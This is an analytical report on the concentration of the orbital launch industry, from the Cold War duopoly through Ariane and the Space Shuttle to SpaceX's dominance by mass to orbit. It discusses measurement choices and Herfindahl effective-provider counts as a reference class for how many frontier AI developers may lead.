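# Space launch from the US–Soviet duopoly to SpaceX's dominance, and what it suggests about the number of frontier AI leaders

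## How launch works and how its concentration is measured

Orbital launch puts satellites, cargo and people into lasting paths around the Earth. The Soviet Union and the United States began it in the late 1950s as rivals, and about a dozen national programmes followed. The share of mass going to orbit carried by SpaceX, an American company, rose from below 10% in 2014 to close to 80% in 2025, according to *Outsourcing the final frontier* (Marcuzzi and Terzi, 2026), a study of the politics and economics of space. The study also reports that the average cost of lifting a kilogram to low Earth orbit (LEO, the region up to about 2,000 km where most satellites now fly) fell from about $87,000 in 1960 to less than $4,000 by 2025.

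Some of the costs of artificial intelligence are falling too, and several frontier AI developers (organisations that train their own general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of the day) compete for the lead. If cheaper launch ended in one dominant firm, cheaper AI might too. Forecasters use a reference class, a set of past cases, to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case. Launch is only one case in such a class, so its value depends on knowing what caused its concentration and how strong that concentration is.

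### Getting to orbit

A satellite stays up because of its sideways speed. A few hundred kilometres up, gravity is nearly as strong as at sea level, so an object at rest there would fall straight down. An object moving sideways at about 7.8 km per second also falls, but the Earth's surface curves away beneath it as fast as it drops. A rocket has to supply that speed plus the roughly 1.6 km per second lost to gravity and air resistance during the climb, about 9.4 km per second in total.

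The rocket equation gives the price of that speed in propellant:

Δv = vₑ × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here Δv is the speed gained, vₑ is the exhaust speed, m₀ is the rocket's mass before the burn and m₁ is its mass afterwards. A good kerosene engine typically has an exhaust speed of 3.3 km per second. With that engine, a rocket must start about 17 times heavier than it finishes to gain 9.4 km per second. This leaves only about 6% of the launch mass for tanks, engines and everything else, including the payload. If the tanks and engines alone weigh 6%, the rocket can reach orbit but carry no payload.

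Rockets get around this problem by using stages, which are sections with their own engines and tanks. Each stage drops away once it is empty, so the rest of the rocket doesn't have to carry dead weight. If two stages each supply half the speed, the rocket ends each burn with 24% of the mass it had when that burn began. The stage's hardware accounts for 6 percentage points, leaving 18% for everything above it. After two stages, 18% of 18%, or a little over 3% of the launch mass, is left for the payload, which is what the customer wants in orbit. The first and largest stage, the booster, does the early lifting. SpaceX's main rocket, the Falcon 9, has two stages and can lift about 23 tonnes to LEO if the company recovers none of the rocket.

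For half a century nearly every rocket flew only once, with the partly reusable Space Shuttle the main exception. Marcuzzi and Terzi trace this practice to Cold War missile engineering (missiles don't need to return). Carrying landing fuel, legs and heat protection also reduces the payload, which is only a few per cent of the rocket to begin with. Recovering and reflying boosters takes a large upfront investment that pays off only over many flights, and there were few flights while rockets were expensive. Discarding rockets was therefore reasonable at the launch rates of the time, but it also helped keep those rates low.

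### What to count

A provider's share depends on the unit counted, and the simplest unit is the launch. *Global Orbital Space Launches 2025 Year in Review*, by the American space-analytics firm BryceTech, lists 325 orbital launches in 2025, including failures. SpaceX made 165 of them, or 51%. The state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), which has a protected home market, made 68, or 21%. But this measure counts a rocket carrying one small satellite the same as one carrying twenty tonnes.

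Counted by spacecraft, SpaceX launched 3,854 of the year's 4,544, or 85%. This measure errs in the opposite direction by counting a shoebox-sized satellite the same as a crewed capsule. It also favours whoever is deploying a large constellation, a fleet of satellites that work together.

Mass to orbit is the closest measure of how much transport a provider supplies. BryceTech puts the 2025 world total at 2,712 tonnes and SpaceX's share at 2,225 tonnes, or 82%, much of it the company's own Starlink internet satellites. SpaceX's share of mass was higher than its 51% share of launches because its average flight carried 13.5 tonnes, compared with 3.0 for other providers.

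Revenue is the least informative of the four measures for launch, although economists would normally prefer it. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, shows 2025 revenue of $4,086 million for its Space segment. The revenues of the company's three segments add up exactly to its total, so the Space figure includes no fees for launching SpaceX's own satellites. State providers also often fly for their own governments without charging a market price. A revenue share would therefore cover only the launches that outside customers pay for, which is a fair but narrower measure. Revenue for the whole company is no substitute because it includes businesses other than launch. Boucher (2026), in *SpaceX Q3 2026*, reports that SpaceX's AI business, which rents out computing power, earned more revenue than Starlink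 in the third quarter of 2026.

### From shares to an effective number of providers

A leader's share leaves out how the rest is divided. A firm with half the market faces a different situation if one rival holds the other half than if fifty rivals do. The Herfindahl index takes this into account. It is the sum of the squared shares of all providers:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

With shares written as fractions, H runs from near zero (many tiny providers) to one (a monopoly). Because the shares are squared, large providers get extra weight and small ones add almost nothing to H. The effective number of providers is 1/H. If four providers each hold a quarter, H is 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25 and the effective number is four. When shares are unequal, the effective number is the number of equal-sized providers that would give the same H.

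For launches in 2025, SpaceX contributes (165/325)² = 0.258 to the index, CASC contributes (68/325)² = 0.044, and all other providers together add about 0.01. The total is roughly 0.31, which gives 3.2 effective providers. For mass, SpaceX contributes 0.673 and the next-largest provider 0.009. The full index is 0.684, which gives 1.46 effective providers. Measured by number of spacecraft, there are about 1.4 effective providers.

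The mass result hardly depends on how accurately the smaller providers' shares are measured. H cannot be less than the square of the leader's share, so with an 82% leader the effective number of providers is at most 1/0.673, or 1.49, however the others divide the rest. The result also shows that simply counting providers reveals little about concentration. BryceTech's *Q1 2026 Global Space Activity* (2026) reports that 25 providers launched in 2025 and that only 13 of them launched in the first quarter of 2026. Most of the 25 launch at most a few times a year.

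A world index treats every provider as a possible choice for every customer, but governments largely keep their own payloads for their own rockets, and the formula cannot correct for this. Within the United States, Marcuzzi and Terzi put SpaceX's share of mass at 94% in 2025, which caps the effective number there at 1.13. An American buyer therefore has less choice than the world figure suggests.

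### Why published shares disagree

SpaceX states in its registration filing that it has launched more than 80% of the world's mass to orbit each year since 2023. Marcuzzi and Terzi write "close to 80 per cent" for 2025, and other figures are near 75%. These figures differ mostly because people count different things over different months.

Payload and capacity are easily confused. SpaceX defines mass to orbit as the payload it deployed, and payload capacity as the theoretical maximum a rocket could deliver. If each of its 165 Falcon 9 flights in 2025 were counted at the full 23 tonnes, SpaceX's total would be about 3,800 tonnes, some 70% more than it carried. The 23-tonne figure also assumes that the company throws the booster away, which it rarely does. A company's share of capacity can be higher or lower than its share of payload, depending on how full its rivals' rockets fly. Marcuzzi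 and Terzi use the term "launch capacity" in their abstract, but in the notes to their charts they describe the mass that each launcher sent to orbit. Their figure is therefore probably a payload share from a different dataset, and its two-point difference from BryceTech's 82% is unremarkable.

Estimates of payload mass differ widely between datasets. Jonathan McDowell, an astronomer who keeps an independent catalogue of launches and satellites, puts American, Chinese and Russian payloads for 2025 at 2,921, 338 and 67 tons, according to Aviation Week's *SpaceOps* (2026). Those three countries alone total 3,326 tons, far more than BryceTech's figure for the whole world. Some of the gap may come from differences in what each source counts as payload, and some from guesswork, since BryceTech estimates a spacecraft's mass when nobody has disclosed it. SpaceX's share therefore has to be calculated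 from a single dataset. Dividing BryceTech's figure for SpaceX by McDowell's total would give about two thirds, which neither source supports.

BryceTech also revises its own numbers. Its *Global Orbital Space Launches Q3 2025* gave 616 tonnes for the quarter, which BryceTech later raised to 640. Published shares may differ by a percentage point or two only because one writer used an older edition.

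The disagreement over how to count test flights of Starship, the much larger rocket that SpaceX is developing, has little effect on the company's share of launch attempts or mass. McDowell's count of 329 launch attempts in 2025 includes three near-orbital Starship tests. Excluding them lowers SpaceX's share of attempts from 51.1% to 50.6%. They should add nothing to its share of mass, because they put no working payload in orbit. Even crediting each test with 100 tonnes, the newest version's design capacity, would raise that share only from 82% to 84% on BryceTech's figures.

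Some figures are wrong. Forrester (2026), in *Data*, a trade-press report on BryceTech's numbers for the last quarter of 2025, gives SpaceX 83% of the world market, counted by launches rather than weight. That can't be a share of launches. The world made 96 launches that quarter, and 83% of them would be 80 flights, nearly half of what SpaceX flew all year. The same report gives Europe 0.2%, which would be a fifth of one launch. Both figures look like shares of mass mislabeled as shares of launches.

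Elon Musk, SpaceX's founder, gave a looser estimate on the company's August earnings call (SpaceX, 2026). He said Falcon rockets launch roughly 2,500 tons a year and the rest of the world around 300, and concluded that SpaceX delivers "80% to 90%" of the total. The lower end of that range fits 2025, but his figure for the rest of the world is too low by BryceTech's count, which is 487 tonnes for 2025 and 333 tonnes for the first six months of 2026.

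### The figures for 2026

SpaceX launched 86% of the mass in the first quarter of 2026, a larger share than in 2025, according to BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches Q1 2026* (2026). Its share fell to 67% in the second quarter, according to BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches Q2 2026*. The table compares both quarters with 2025. The percentages and effective numbers are calculated from BryceTech's totals.

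| Period | Launches: world / SpaceX | Spacecraft: world / SpaceX | Mass in tonnes: world / SpaceX | Effective providers by mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 325 / 165 (51%) | 4,544 / 3,854 (85%) | 2,712 / 2,225 (82%) | 1.46 |
| January–March 2026 | 72 / 40 (56%) | 1,216 / 1,047 (86%) | 647 / 556 (86%) | 1.34 |
| April–June 2026 | 81 / 37 (46%) | 1,150 / 791 (69%) | 733 / 491 (67%) | 2.11 |
| First half of 2026 | 153 / 77 (50%) | 2,366 / 1,838 (78%) | 1,380 / 1,047 (76%) | 1.70 |

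A share of about 75% is thus right for the first half of 2026 but too low for 2025. SpaceX's own figures closely match BryceTech's. In its second-quarter results, SpaceX (2026) reported 78 launches and 1,041 tonnes for the half-year. That is one launch more than BryceTech counted, possibly because SpaceX included the suborbital Starship test it flew in May.

It is too early to tell whether the second quarter was the start of a decline. BryceTech attributes the quarter's dip in spacecraft and mass more to the deployment schedules of a few commercial constellations than to underlying demand. Shares swing when one operator pauses and another catches up. Still, 67% is low for a company that had been above 80% for three years running, and the effective number of providers rose by more than half in three months. A full year's figures will be better evidence of a trend than either quarter's.

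The evidence since June is patchier. Dexter (2026), in *В августе 2026 года ракеты стартовали почти каждый день*, a tally on the Russian technology site iXBT, counted 205 orbital launches from January through August. The Falcon 9 made 13 of the 26 launches in August. In September it flew only seven times, according to Dexter's *Россия заняла третье место по числу космических запусков в сентябре*, but was still the world's busiest rocket. *全球民商火箭位次出炉* (东方财富网, 2026), on a Chinese finance site, cites the tracking service Flight Atlas for a world total of nearly 1,900 tonnes launched by 28 September. Flight Atlas's count of "over 170" launches is hard to reconcile with Dexter's 205 a month earlier, so its tonnage deserves some caution too. The tonnage is at least plausible, since BryceTech's total for the first nine months of 2025 was 1,936 tonnes.

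The Flight Atlas figures also list about 52 tonnes of payload in orbit for Starship's fourteenth flight, in September, as much as four average Falcon 9 flights carried the year before. *SpaceX wants to launch next Starship this month (and catch it, too)* (2026), a Space.com article published before the flight, noted that Starship had never deployed working payloads into orbit. From now on, a tally of payload mass that omits Starship will understate SpaceX's share.

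## From two superpowers to many national programmes, 1957 to the 1990s

The first rockets to reach orbit were long-range missiles carrying satellites instead of warheads. An intercontinental missile reaches about 7 km per second and an orbit needs 7.8, so a lighter load or an extra stage can make up the difference. The Soviet Union's R-7 missile failed on its first flight in May 1957, broke up in July and flew its full range in August. On 4 October a modified R-7 put Sputnik 1 into orbit. Soviet engineers had designed the missile to carry a warhead of several tonnes, and the satellite weighed only 84 kg.

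The United States followed on 1 February 1958 with Explorer 1, on a rocket derived from the Army's Redstone missile. *Competition, Procurement and Learning-by-Doing in the Space Launch Industry* (Su, Yang and Sweeting, 2026) notes that the Atlas and Titan rockets, which carried American satellites for decades, also grew out of missiles. A superpower's military had therefore already paid much of the cost of its launchers. Even so, in 1958 the United States reached orbit in only five of 23 attempts, and the Soviet Union in one of five.

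### Two states, and then mostly one

The table groups by decade the yearly counts of successful launches from NASA (2023), the American space agency. It counts nine flights as American because they used American rockets, although NASA lists them under Italy and Australia. The effective numbers are calculated the same way as for 2025 and treat the European Space Agency (ESA) as one state.

| Period | United States | Soviet Union / Russia | All others | Effective number of launching states |
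|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–59 | 15 (71%) | 6 (29%) | 0 | 1.7 |
| 1960s | 472 (55%) | 378 (44%) | 4 (under 1%) | 2.0 |
| 1970s | 265 (23%) | 866 (75%) | 31 (3%) | 1.6 |
| 1980s | 153 (13%) | 931 (81%) | 71 (6%) | 1.5 |
| 1990s | 290 (34%) | 417 (49%) | 150 (18%) | 2.7 |

The United States and the Soviet Union were evenly matched only in the 1960s. In the 1970s American launches fell by more than two fifths while Soviet launches more than doubled, and by the 1980s the Soviet Union was making four of every five successful launches. That is a larger share than SpaceX's 51% in 2025, although the Soviet figure, from NASA, covers a state rather than a firm and excludes failed launches.

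However, the Soviet Union's higher launch count overstates how much it accomplished in orbit compared with the United States. Soviet photographic spy satellites typically worked for only a few weeks, so the military had to keep replacing them, while American satellites tended to last longer.

More than half of the apparent spread of launch in the 1990s came from the decline of the largest launcher, Russia, as roughly estimated from NASA's counts. The Washington think tank CSIS attributes the end of the two-power pattern to the Soviet collapse, which slowed Russia's launch rate, and to the arrival of other countries. Launches by the smaller programmes rose from 71 to 150, and their share of the total nearly tripled. Had Russia kept up the Soviet rate of the 1980s, that share would have reached only 11%, and the effective number would have been about 2.0 instead of 2.7.

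### The states that followed

Other states reached orbit one at a time over the following decades. The table gives the first success of each with its own rocket.

| Year | State | Rocket |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Soviet Union | Sputnik (modified R-7) |
| 1958 | United States | Juno I |
| 1965 | France | Diamant A |
| 1970 | Japan | Lambda-4S |
| 1970 | China | Long March 1 |
| 1971 | United Kingdom | Black Arrow |
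| 1979 | ESA members jointly | Ariane 1 |
| 1980 | India | SLV |
| 1988 | Israel | Shavit |
| 2009 | Iran | Safir |
| 2012 | Italy, within a European programme | Vega |
| 2012 | North Korea | Unha-3 |
| 2013 | South Korea | Naro-1 |
| 2018 | New Zealand | Electron |
| 2026 | Germany | Spectrum |

The last two entries differ from the rest because private companies built the rockets. Rocket Lab, an American–New Zealand firm, flies the Electron. The German firm Isar Aerospace launched the Spectrum from Norway on 5 September 2026. The Spectrum's target capacity is up to 1,000 kg to LEO (ESA, 2026), less than a twentieth of a Falcon 9's.

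Britain is the clearest case of a state giving up its launch programme. Its government announced the end of Black Arrow in July 1971, three months before the rocket's only success. France flew its last Diamant in 1975, after ten successful launches, but moved its effort into Ariane. Ukraine inherited part of the Soviet rocket industry in 1991 and effectively lost the ability to build orbital rockets after its break with Russia in the mid-2010s.

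Europe, India and Israel all entered while the average cost of reaching LEO was flat, so cheaper launch doesn't explain their entry. According to the University of Cambridge's research summary *Space cargo costs could fall more than 90% by 2040*, that cost stopped falling in the early 1970s, at around $20,000 per kilogram, and stayed there until the early 1990s.

Security explains more, because a rocket that can orbit a satellite can, with changes, deliver a warhead, and a state that already has the missile is partway to a launcher. France tested an atomic bomb in 1960 and its first nuclear ballistic missiles in 1967, and the Diamant launcher came out of the same research. China's Long March 1 was also derived from a missile, and outside analysts believe Israel's Shavit was too. Spy satellites were another reason, since governments are reluctant to hand a secret payload to a foreign launch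 crew. Japan is an exception, as a University of Tokyo institute developed the Lambda-4S for science, without a missile programme.

Prestige also mattered, though how much is harder to judge. In *Europeanization of Space*, a history of Ariane's origins, Venditti (2019) lists it among Europe's reasons for wanting its own communications satellites and says it mattered most to the French. Venditti also lists an economic reason, winning contracts for European industry, and a political one, challenging the American monopoly on a new technology whose future value was already clear.

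None of the newcomers came near the leaders' scale. France made ten successful Diamant launches over nearly ten years, while the Soviet Union, which launched 99 times in 1976, averaged ten launches about every five weeks that year. According to NASA, India had reached orbit 14 times and Israel four times by September 2003, compared with 2,702 times for the Soviet Union and Russia together. Unlike the newcomers, the superpowers had large military and civilian satellite fleets to launch.

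A programme that flies twice a year has few launches over which to spread its fixed costs, and it also can't easily gain the experience that makes rockets more reliable. Su and colleagues looked for learning-by-doing, a gain in reliability or cost from a producer's own accumulated experience, in launches from all the main spacefaring powers since 1985. Holding differences between rocket families constant, they found that doubling a family's number of flights in the preceding two years raised its chance of success by about 1.3 percentage points. Since the average success rate was already 96%, this cut failures by roughly a third.

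### How Symphonie led to Ariane

Whether a small programme was worth its cost depended largely on whether a state could count on someone else's rockets. The United States had launched European scientific satellites free or cheaply since the early 1960s, so Britain concluded that Europe should go on relying on American rockets. In 1966 the British government argued that the launcher Europe was jointly developing would be obsolete and uncompetitive by the end of the decade. The French didn't dispute that American rockets were better, but they worried about what Washington would do when a European satellite threatened American business.

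That threat would come from communications satellites. They work best in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km above the equator, where a satellite circles the Earth once a day and so stays over the same spot. Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964, ran the global system. Its members' votes were based on their investment. The American member, Comsat, started with 61% of the votes and the European members together had 30%, which gave Comsat a veto in practice. A presidential directive of September 1965 prohibited American agencies from giving help that would significantly encourage other countries to develop communications satellite systems of their own.

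In June 1967 France and West Germany agreed to build Symphonie, a pair of experimental communications satellites. Europe was developing a rocket, Europa, but progress was slow and its budget was disputed, so in 1968 the partners asked NASA to launch the satellites. As Venditti recounts, NASA agreed on condition that the two sides "could arrive at a mutual understanding of the experimental character of the project". This meant the satellites could be used for demonstrations but not for regular commercial or government traffic.

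The United States agreed to launch Symphonie, although popular accounts sometimes say it refused. But the project's directors took the condition as a refusal to launch any operational satellite that might follow, and an experimental satellite with no successor was of little use to a country hoping to build an industry.

They had more reason to worry after 1969, when NASA invited Europe to join its plans for after the Moon landings, including the reusable Space Shuttle. The Americans wanted Europe to contribute at least 10% of the Shuttle's development cost, then projected at $10 billion. A 10% share was roughly what a European launcher would cost to develop, and Europe could not afford both. In return the Americans offered launches for any peaceful purpose consistent with international agreements, which left open how much say Intelsat would have over a rival European system.

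The American position on this point changed within four months, under pressure from Comsat and the American aerospace industry. In a letter of October 1970, the State Department said the United States would launch a regional satellite unless Intelsat found against the satellite. The Europeans understood this to mean that only a two-thirds vote could block a launch. A second letter, in February 1971, required a two-thirds vote in favour. Intelsat had 77 members, so if all of them voted, Europe now needed 52 supporters instead of 26. Washington later dropped the link between launches and joining the Shuttle programme, but kept the two-thirds rule.

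Meanwhile the European alternative was failing. On 5 November 1971 the first Europa II, the version meant for Symphonie, exploded soon after launch. European governments cancelled the programme in April 1973 and in July agreed on a package of projects to replace it. France got a new launcher, later called Ariane, and would pay most of its cost. West Germany led work on Spacelab, a laboratory that would fly inside the Shuttle, and Britain got a maritime communications satellite. American Delta rockets did launch the two Symphonie satellites, in December 1974 and August 1975, more than a year after the decision to build Ariane. France and West Germany had first confirmed in writing that the satellites were experimental.

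It is hard to say how much the American terms contributed to Ariane. France had wanted its own launcher since the early 1960s, and Venditti reports that French, German and Belgian delegates were already warning in November 1970, before the second letter, that they would build one without the others if necessary. The terms probably mattered most by weakening the case for buying American launches. British ministers could show that this would save money, but they could not promise that the launches would be available.

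### A market for other people's satellites

Ariane first reached orbit on 24 December 1979. Unlike the superpowers, Europe had too few government satellites to keep a rocket production line going. The official who proposed a company to sell Ariane launches recalls in the trade magazine Via Satellite (2026) that selling to the whole world was the only way to keep up the planned launch rate. Intelsat, whose voting rules had worried the Europeans, placed its first order in 1977, two years before the rocket flew. ESA let the new company, Arianespace, use the technology that member governments had paid for, so its prices didn't have to recover the cost of developing the rocket. In exchange, Arianespace kept the factories and launch site ready.

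Arianespace also benefited from American launch problems. NASA had been selling satellite launches on the Shuttle, but the government ended those sales after the Challenger accident in January 1986. American rockets of all kinds reached orbit only six times that year, down from 17 the year before. By the mid-1990s Ariane had more than half of the world's commercial launch market. Yet ESA's 88 successful launches in the 1990s, including those for European governments, were only about a tenth of the world total.

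Private satellite operators did buy launches from other countries. The American operator PanAmSat launched its first satellite on Europe's first Ariane 4 in June 1988, and its Galaxy 15 was the twentieth satellite Arianespace had launched for it, according to Arianespace (2005). Galaxy 15 shared its rocket with Syracuse 3A, a French military satellite. PanAmSat could have chosen another country's rocket, while the French military was using one its own government had helped pay for.

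China and Russia entered this market in the 1990s with rockets that their governments had already developed. A Chinese Long March 3 launched the American-built AsiaSat 1 in April 1990, and Russia's Proton carried its first satellite for a Western commercial operator, Astra 1F, in April 1996. Both countries could undercut Western prices, but they depended on American permission, because most commercial satellites were American or had American parts and needed an export licence. The United States used that power to limit competition. A 1989 agreement limited China to nine foreign satellites through 1994, and a 1993 agreement limited Russia to eight commercial launches to high orbits through 2000. Both agreements also restricted how far the two countries could undercut Western prices. In 1999 the United States tightened its export rules, which in practice kept most Western satellites off Chinese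 rockets.

Western partners made it easier for Russian and Ukrainian rockets to enter the commercial market. The *Quarterly Launch Report* (1999) from the FAA, the American agency that licenses commercial launches, describes the arrival of Sea Launch, a consortium led by Boeing. Sea Launch sold flights on a Ukrainian and Russian rocket that had come out of the Soviet industry, and launched it from a converted drilling rig in the Pacific.

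### Governments kept buying at home

The commercial market attracted attention because its customers could choose their launch provider, but most launches were for governments. Su and colleagues' data show that civil and military government launches were the majority, both in the United States and worldwide, until SpaceX began launching Starlink, except briefly in the late 1990s, when the dot-com boom led to a surge in commercial satellites.

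Governments rarely used foreign rockets. Su and colleagues examined 1,934 government launches between 1985 and 2024 on medium and heavy rockets, which can lift between 2 and 50 tonnes to LEO, excluding crewed flights and most test flights. Only 7.5% of the launches, about 145, used a foreign rocket. The Chinese government never used one, and the American government did so for only 2% of its launches, all of them joint missions with other countries.

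Even 7.5% overstates how often governments chose foreign rockets. Of those 145 or so launches, 41% were Russian missions between 1991 and 2006 on rockets built in Ukraine. These were Soviet designs that became foreign when the Soviet Union broke up. Without these missions, the figure falls to about 4.4%. Most of the rest were launches for European countries, India and Japan, whose own rockets were for much of the period too few or too small for everything they wanted to launch.

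The sample is biased towards domestic buying because it covers only powers that have rockets. More than eighty countries have operated satellites, but most have no launcher and must buy launches abroad. The figure therefore applies only to governments that can choose between a domestic and a foreign rocket, and nearly all of them choose their own.

Some countries were willing to pay extra for independent access to space. When the council of the European Space Research Organisation adopted a new programme in 1971, it gave European launchers priority as long as they cost no more than 125% of a comparable foreign rocket. The limit did not apply if the United States refused a launch. Independence remains a goal in Europe. *First orbital flight of the SPECTRUM commercial launch vehicle from Germany* (2026), an announcement from the German aerospace centre (DLR), describes privately developed rockets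 as a key part of Europe's independent access to space.

Economists call such reserved business captive demand, and it let so many programmes survive on a few launches a year. It also meant a better or cheaper rocket won fewer customers than it would have in an open market. Ariane could take PanAmSat's business from American rockets, but it could not have won the launches of China's military satellites at any price. By the end of the 1990s, several states and a European consortium had the technology to reach orbit, but the largest buyers still bought almost all their launches from domestic providers.

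## The Space Shuttle: reuse that did not make launch cheap

While Europe, China and India built expendable rockets, the United States set out to replace its own with a reusable vehicle, the Space Shuttle, which flew from April 1981 to July 2011. Its orbiter, a winged spacecraft with a crew and a cargo bay, landed on a runway after each mission. Its two solid-fuel boosters came down by parachute for reuse, so the only large part it discarded was the propellant tank. The government also backed the Shuttle as the country's main launcher for its first five years. If reuse and state support were enough to make one launch provider dominant, the Shuttle should have dominated.

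### When reuse pays

The cost C of a flight on a partly reusable rocket has four parts:

C = B/n + R + E + F/f

B is the cost of building the reusable hardware, and n is the number of flights it makes before it wears out. R is the cost of refurbishment, the inspection and repair between flights. E is the cost of the propellant and discarded parts for each flight. F is the provider's yearly fixed cost, such as launch pads and permanent staff, and f is the number of flights its whole fleet makes in a year.

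The comparison with an expendable rocket must also allow for the payload lost to recovery equipment. Suppose an expendable flight costs A, and the reusable rocket carries a fraction k of the expendable's payload. The reusable rocket is cheaper per kilogram only if C is less than kA. Setting the two equal gives the number of flights at which the reusable hardware breaks even:

n = B / (kA − R − E − F/f)

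In an invented example, an expendable rocket carries ten tonnes for $60 million, all costs included. A version with a reusable booster carries eight tonnes, so it must cost less than $48 million per flight to be cheaper per tonne. The booster costs $50 million to build and $10 million to refurbish, and the upper stage and propellant cost $20 million per flight. Fixed costs are $60 million a year, or $6 million per flight at ten flights a year. That leaves 48 − 10 − 20 − 6 = $12 million per flight to cover the cost of building the booster, which breaks even on its fifth flight (50/12 ≈ 4.2).

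| Flights per year | Fixed cost per flight | Flights each booster needs to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $20 million | never |
| 4 | $15 million | 17 |
| 5 | $12 million | 9 |
| 10 | $6 million | 5 |
| 20 | $3 million | 4 |

At three flights a year, fixed costs cancel out the savings from reuse, however often each booster flies. At high launch rates, the booster pays for itself quickly, and after that refurbishment and discarded parts affect the cost of a launch more than further reuse does.

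The provider must also recover the cost of developing the reusable rocket. If each booster makes 20 flights and the fleet makes ten a year, a flight costs $38.5 million, $9.5 million less than launching the same payload on the expendable rocket. A development cost of $950 million would then take 100 flights, or ten years, to recover, even without interest.

### A plan for a flight a week

NASA first wanted a piloted, reusable booster as well as a reusable orbiter. In May 1971 the White House budget office proposed to cap the agency's spending. *The Space Shuttle Decision* (Heppenheimer, 1999) recounts that the resulting limit of $1 billion a year for the Shuttle was enough for the orbiter but not for the piloted booster.

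NASA had hired economists to compare the designs. In *Economic Analysis of the Space Shuttle System*, Heiss and Morgenstern (1972) estimated that the fully reusable version would cost $12.8 billion to develop and equip, and $4.6 million per flight. The type NASA chose would cost less up front, about $7.5 billion, but more per flight. Heiss and Morgenstern thought up to about $10 million per launch was justifiable. NASA was saving on development by accepting higher R and E for as long as the Shuttle flew.

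Heiss and Morgenstern calculated that the cheaper design would break even at 25 to 30 flights a year, and they expected 43 to 52. In 1972 NASA planned 581 flights over twelve years, or 48 a year. Fully loaded, those flights would have carried about 1,300 tonnes a year, nearly half of what the world launched in 2025. The economists thought such rates plausible because American space activity in the late 1960s had been equivalent to about 61 Shuttle flights a year. But the United States launched much less often in the 1970s.

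The Shuttle's expected saving depended on satellites, which it was supposed to bring back for repair and reuse. A reusable "space tug" would fetch those in higher orbits, but NASA never built it. *Analysis Of Cost Estimates For The Space Shuttle And Two Alternate Programs* (1973), by Congress's auditors at GAO, reports NASA's claim that the Shuttle would save $5.2 billion by 1990 compared with existing rockets, out of a total of $48.3 billion. NASA expected to save $8.3 billion on satellites alone. By its estimates, everything else, including development, would cost $3.1 billion more with the Shuttle.

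The GAO also discounted future costs and savings, since the spending would come years before the savings. At a 10% discount rate, the Shuttle came out slightly more expensive than existing rockets through 1990 and became cheaper only if the comparison extended past that year. The auditors doubted that it would save money at all and advised Congress to judge it on other grounds. NASA replied that economics had never been the main justification for the Shuttle. It wanted a vehicle that could carry people routinely and retrieve satellites, which existing rockets could not do.

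### Nine flights in the best year

The Shuttle made 135 flights in thirty years. Its busiest year was 1985, with nine flights (Pielke, 2011, *Space Shuttle Costs*). NASA had planned for 581 flights by the end of 1990, but the Shuttle had made fewer than 40.

Customers were available in 1985, so weak demand doesn't explain why the Shuttle peaked at nine flights that year. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that those flights had already strained the system and that NASA would probably have failed to make the 15 scheduled for 1986. Spare parts were scarce, and some workers at the Florida launch site worked 72 hours a week or more. The two crew simulators could train astronauts for at most 12 to 15 flights a year, while NASA was aiming for 24 by 1990. The people trying to speed up NASA's procedures also had to prepare the next flight, which took priority.

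NASA had badly underestimated this work. In 1973 it expected that launching a Shuttle would take fewer people than launching the Titan IIIC, a smaller, uncrewed rocket. The programme eventually needed 35,000 people to service and maintain the vehicles, according to Physics Today's *Cheap access to space still a distant dream* (2011).

NASA had also assumed that it would lose no more than one orbiter in the first 1,000 flights. It lost two in 135, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and fourteen astronauts died. At that rate, NASA would have lost eight or nine orbiters over the 581 planned flights, more than the planned fleet of five.

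### What a flight cost

Hanushek (1985), testifying to the Senate for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), showed how much the cost of a Shuttle flight depended on the flight rate. He put the full cost per flight at $150 million with 24 flights a year, $186 million with 18 and $258 million with 12, all in 1982 dollars. Each figure is $42 million plus about $2.6 billion in yearly costs divided by the number of flights. The yearly costs include developing the system and buying the orbiters.

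Extending the same line to the Shuttle's average of 4.5 flights a year gives about $620 million, or $1.25 billion in 2010 dollars. Pielke later found a similar figure from actual spending, although the match is partly luck because the two calculations treat development differently.

Flying more often would have cut the cost per flight a great deal, but not to the level originally promised. At 48 flights a year, the line still gives $96 million a flight. Each extra flight added $42 million, or about $19 million in 1971 dollars, nearly double the $10 million that Heiss and Morgenstern had thought justifiable.

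Published costs per flight differ by a factor of more than twenty, depending on what they include. The table converts four of them to 2010 dollars, using the price adjustments in Pielke's data. The cost per kilogram assumes a full load of 27,500 kg to LEO, the figure Jones (2018) uses in *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost*.

| What the figure includes | Cost per flight | Cost per kg |
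|---|---|---|
| All spending, 1971–2010 (Pielke) | $1.5 billion | $54,500 |
| Spending in the operational years, 1982–2010 (Pielke) | $1.2 billion | $43,600 |
| NASA's average operating cost, 1993 | $590 million | $21,400 |
| NASA's saving from cancelling one flight, 1993 | $63 million | $2,300 |

The 1993 figures, from GAO's *Space Transportation* (1993), are $413.5 million and $44.4 million before adjusting for inflation. The higher one omits about $30 billion of development spending and more than $1 billion a year for upgrades. The gap between the two means that almost 90% of the operating cost was fixed in the short run. Jones blames the Shuttle's expense largely on refurbishment, which is consistent with the GAO's figures. NASA had to keep the refurbishment workforce on the payroll however often the Shuttle flew, so work that looks like R in the formula had become part of F.

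Marginal cost is useful for deciding whether to add a flight, but full cost is the test of whether the programme made launch cheaper, and the Shuttle failed it. Jones puts the average for rockets introduced between 1970 and 2000 at $18,500 per kilogram in 2018 dollars, and the Shuttle at $61,700. Even NASA's average operating cost for the Shuttle comes to about $24,000 per kilogram in the same dollars, still above that average.

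The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Shuttle, since part of the money paid for carrying astronauts, which a satellite launcher doesn't do. But the Shuttle's design meant that even a satellite launch required a crew, a cabin, wings and a heat shield. An empty orbiter weighed nearly 80 tonnes, almost three times its maximum cargo.

### Filling the Shuttle, and then emptying it

The American government tried to raise the Shuttle's flight rate by moving payloads to it from other rockets. In the White House's *Space Transportation System* (1981), President Reagan made the Shuttle the primary launcher for military and civil government missions. The following July, the White House (1982) announced that the government would keep flying expendable rockets only until the Shuttle could meet its needs.

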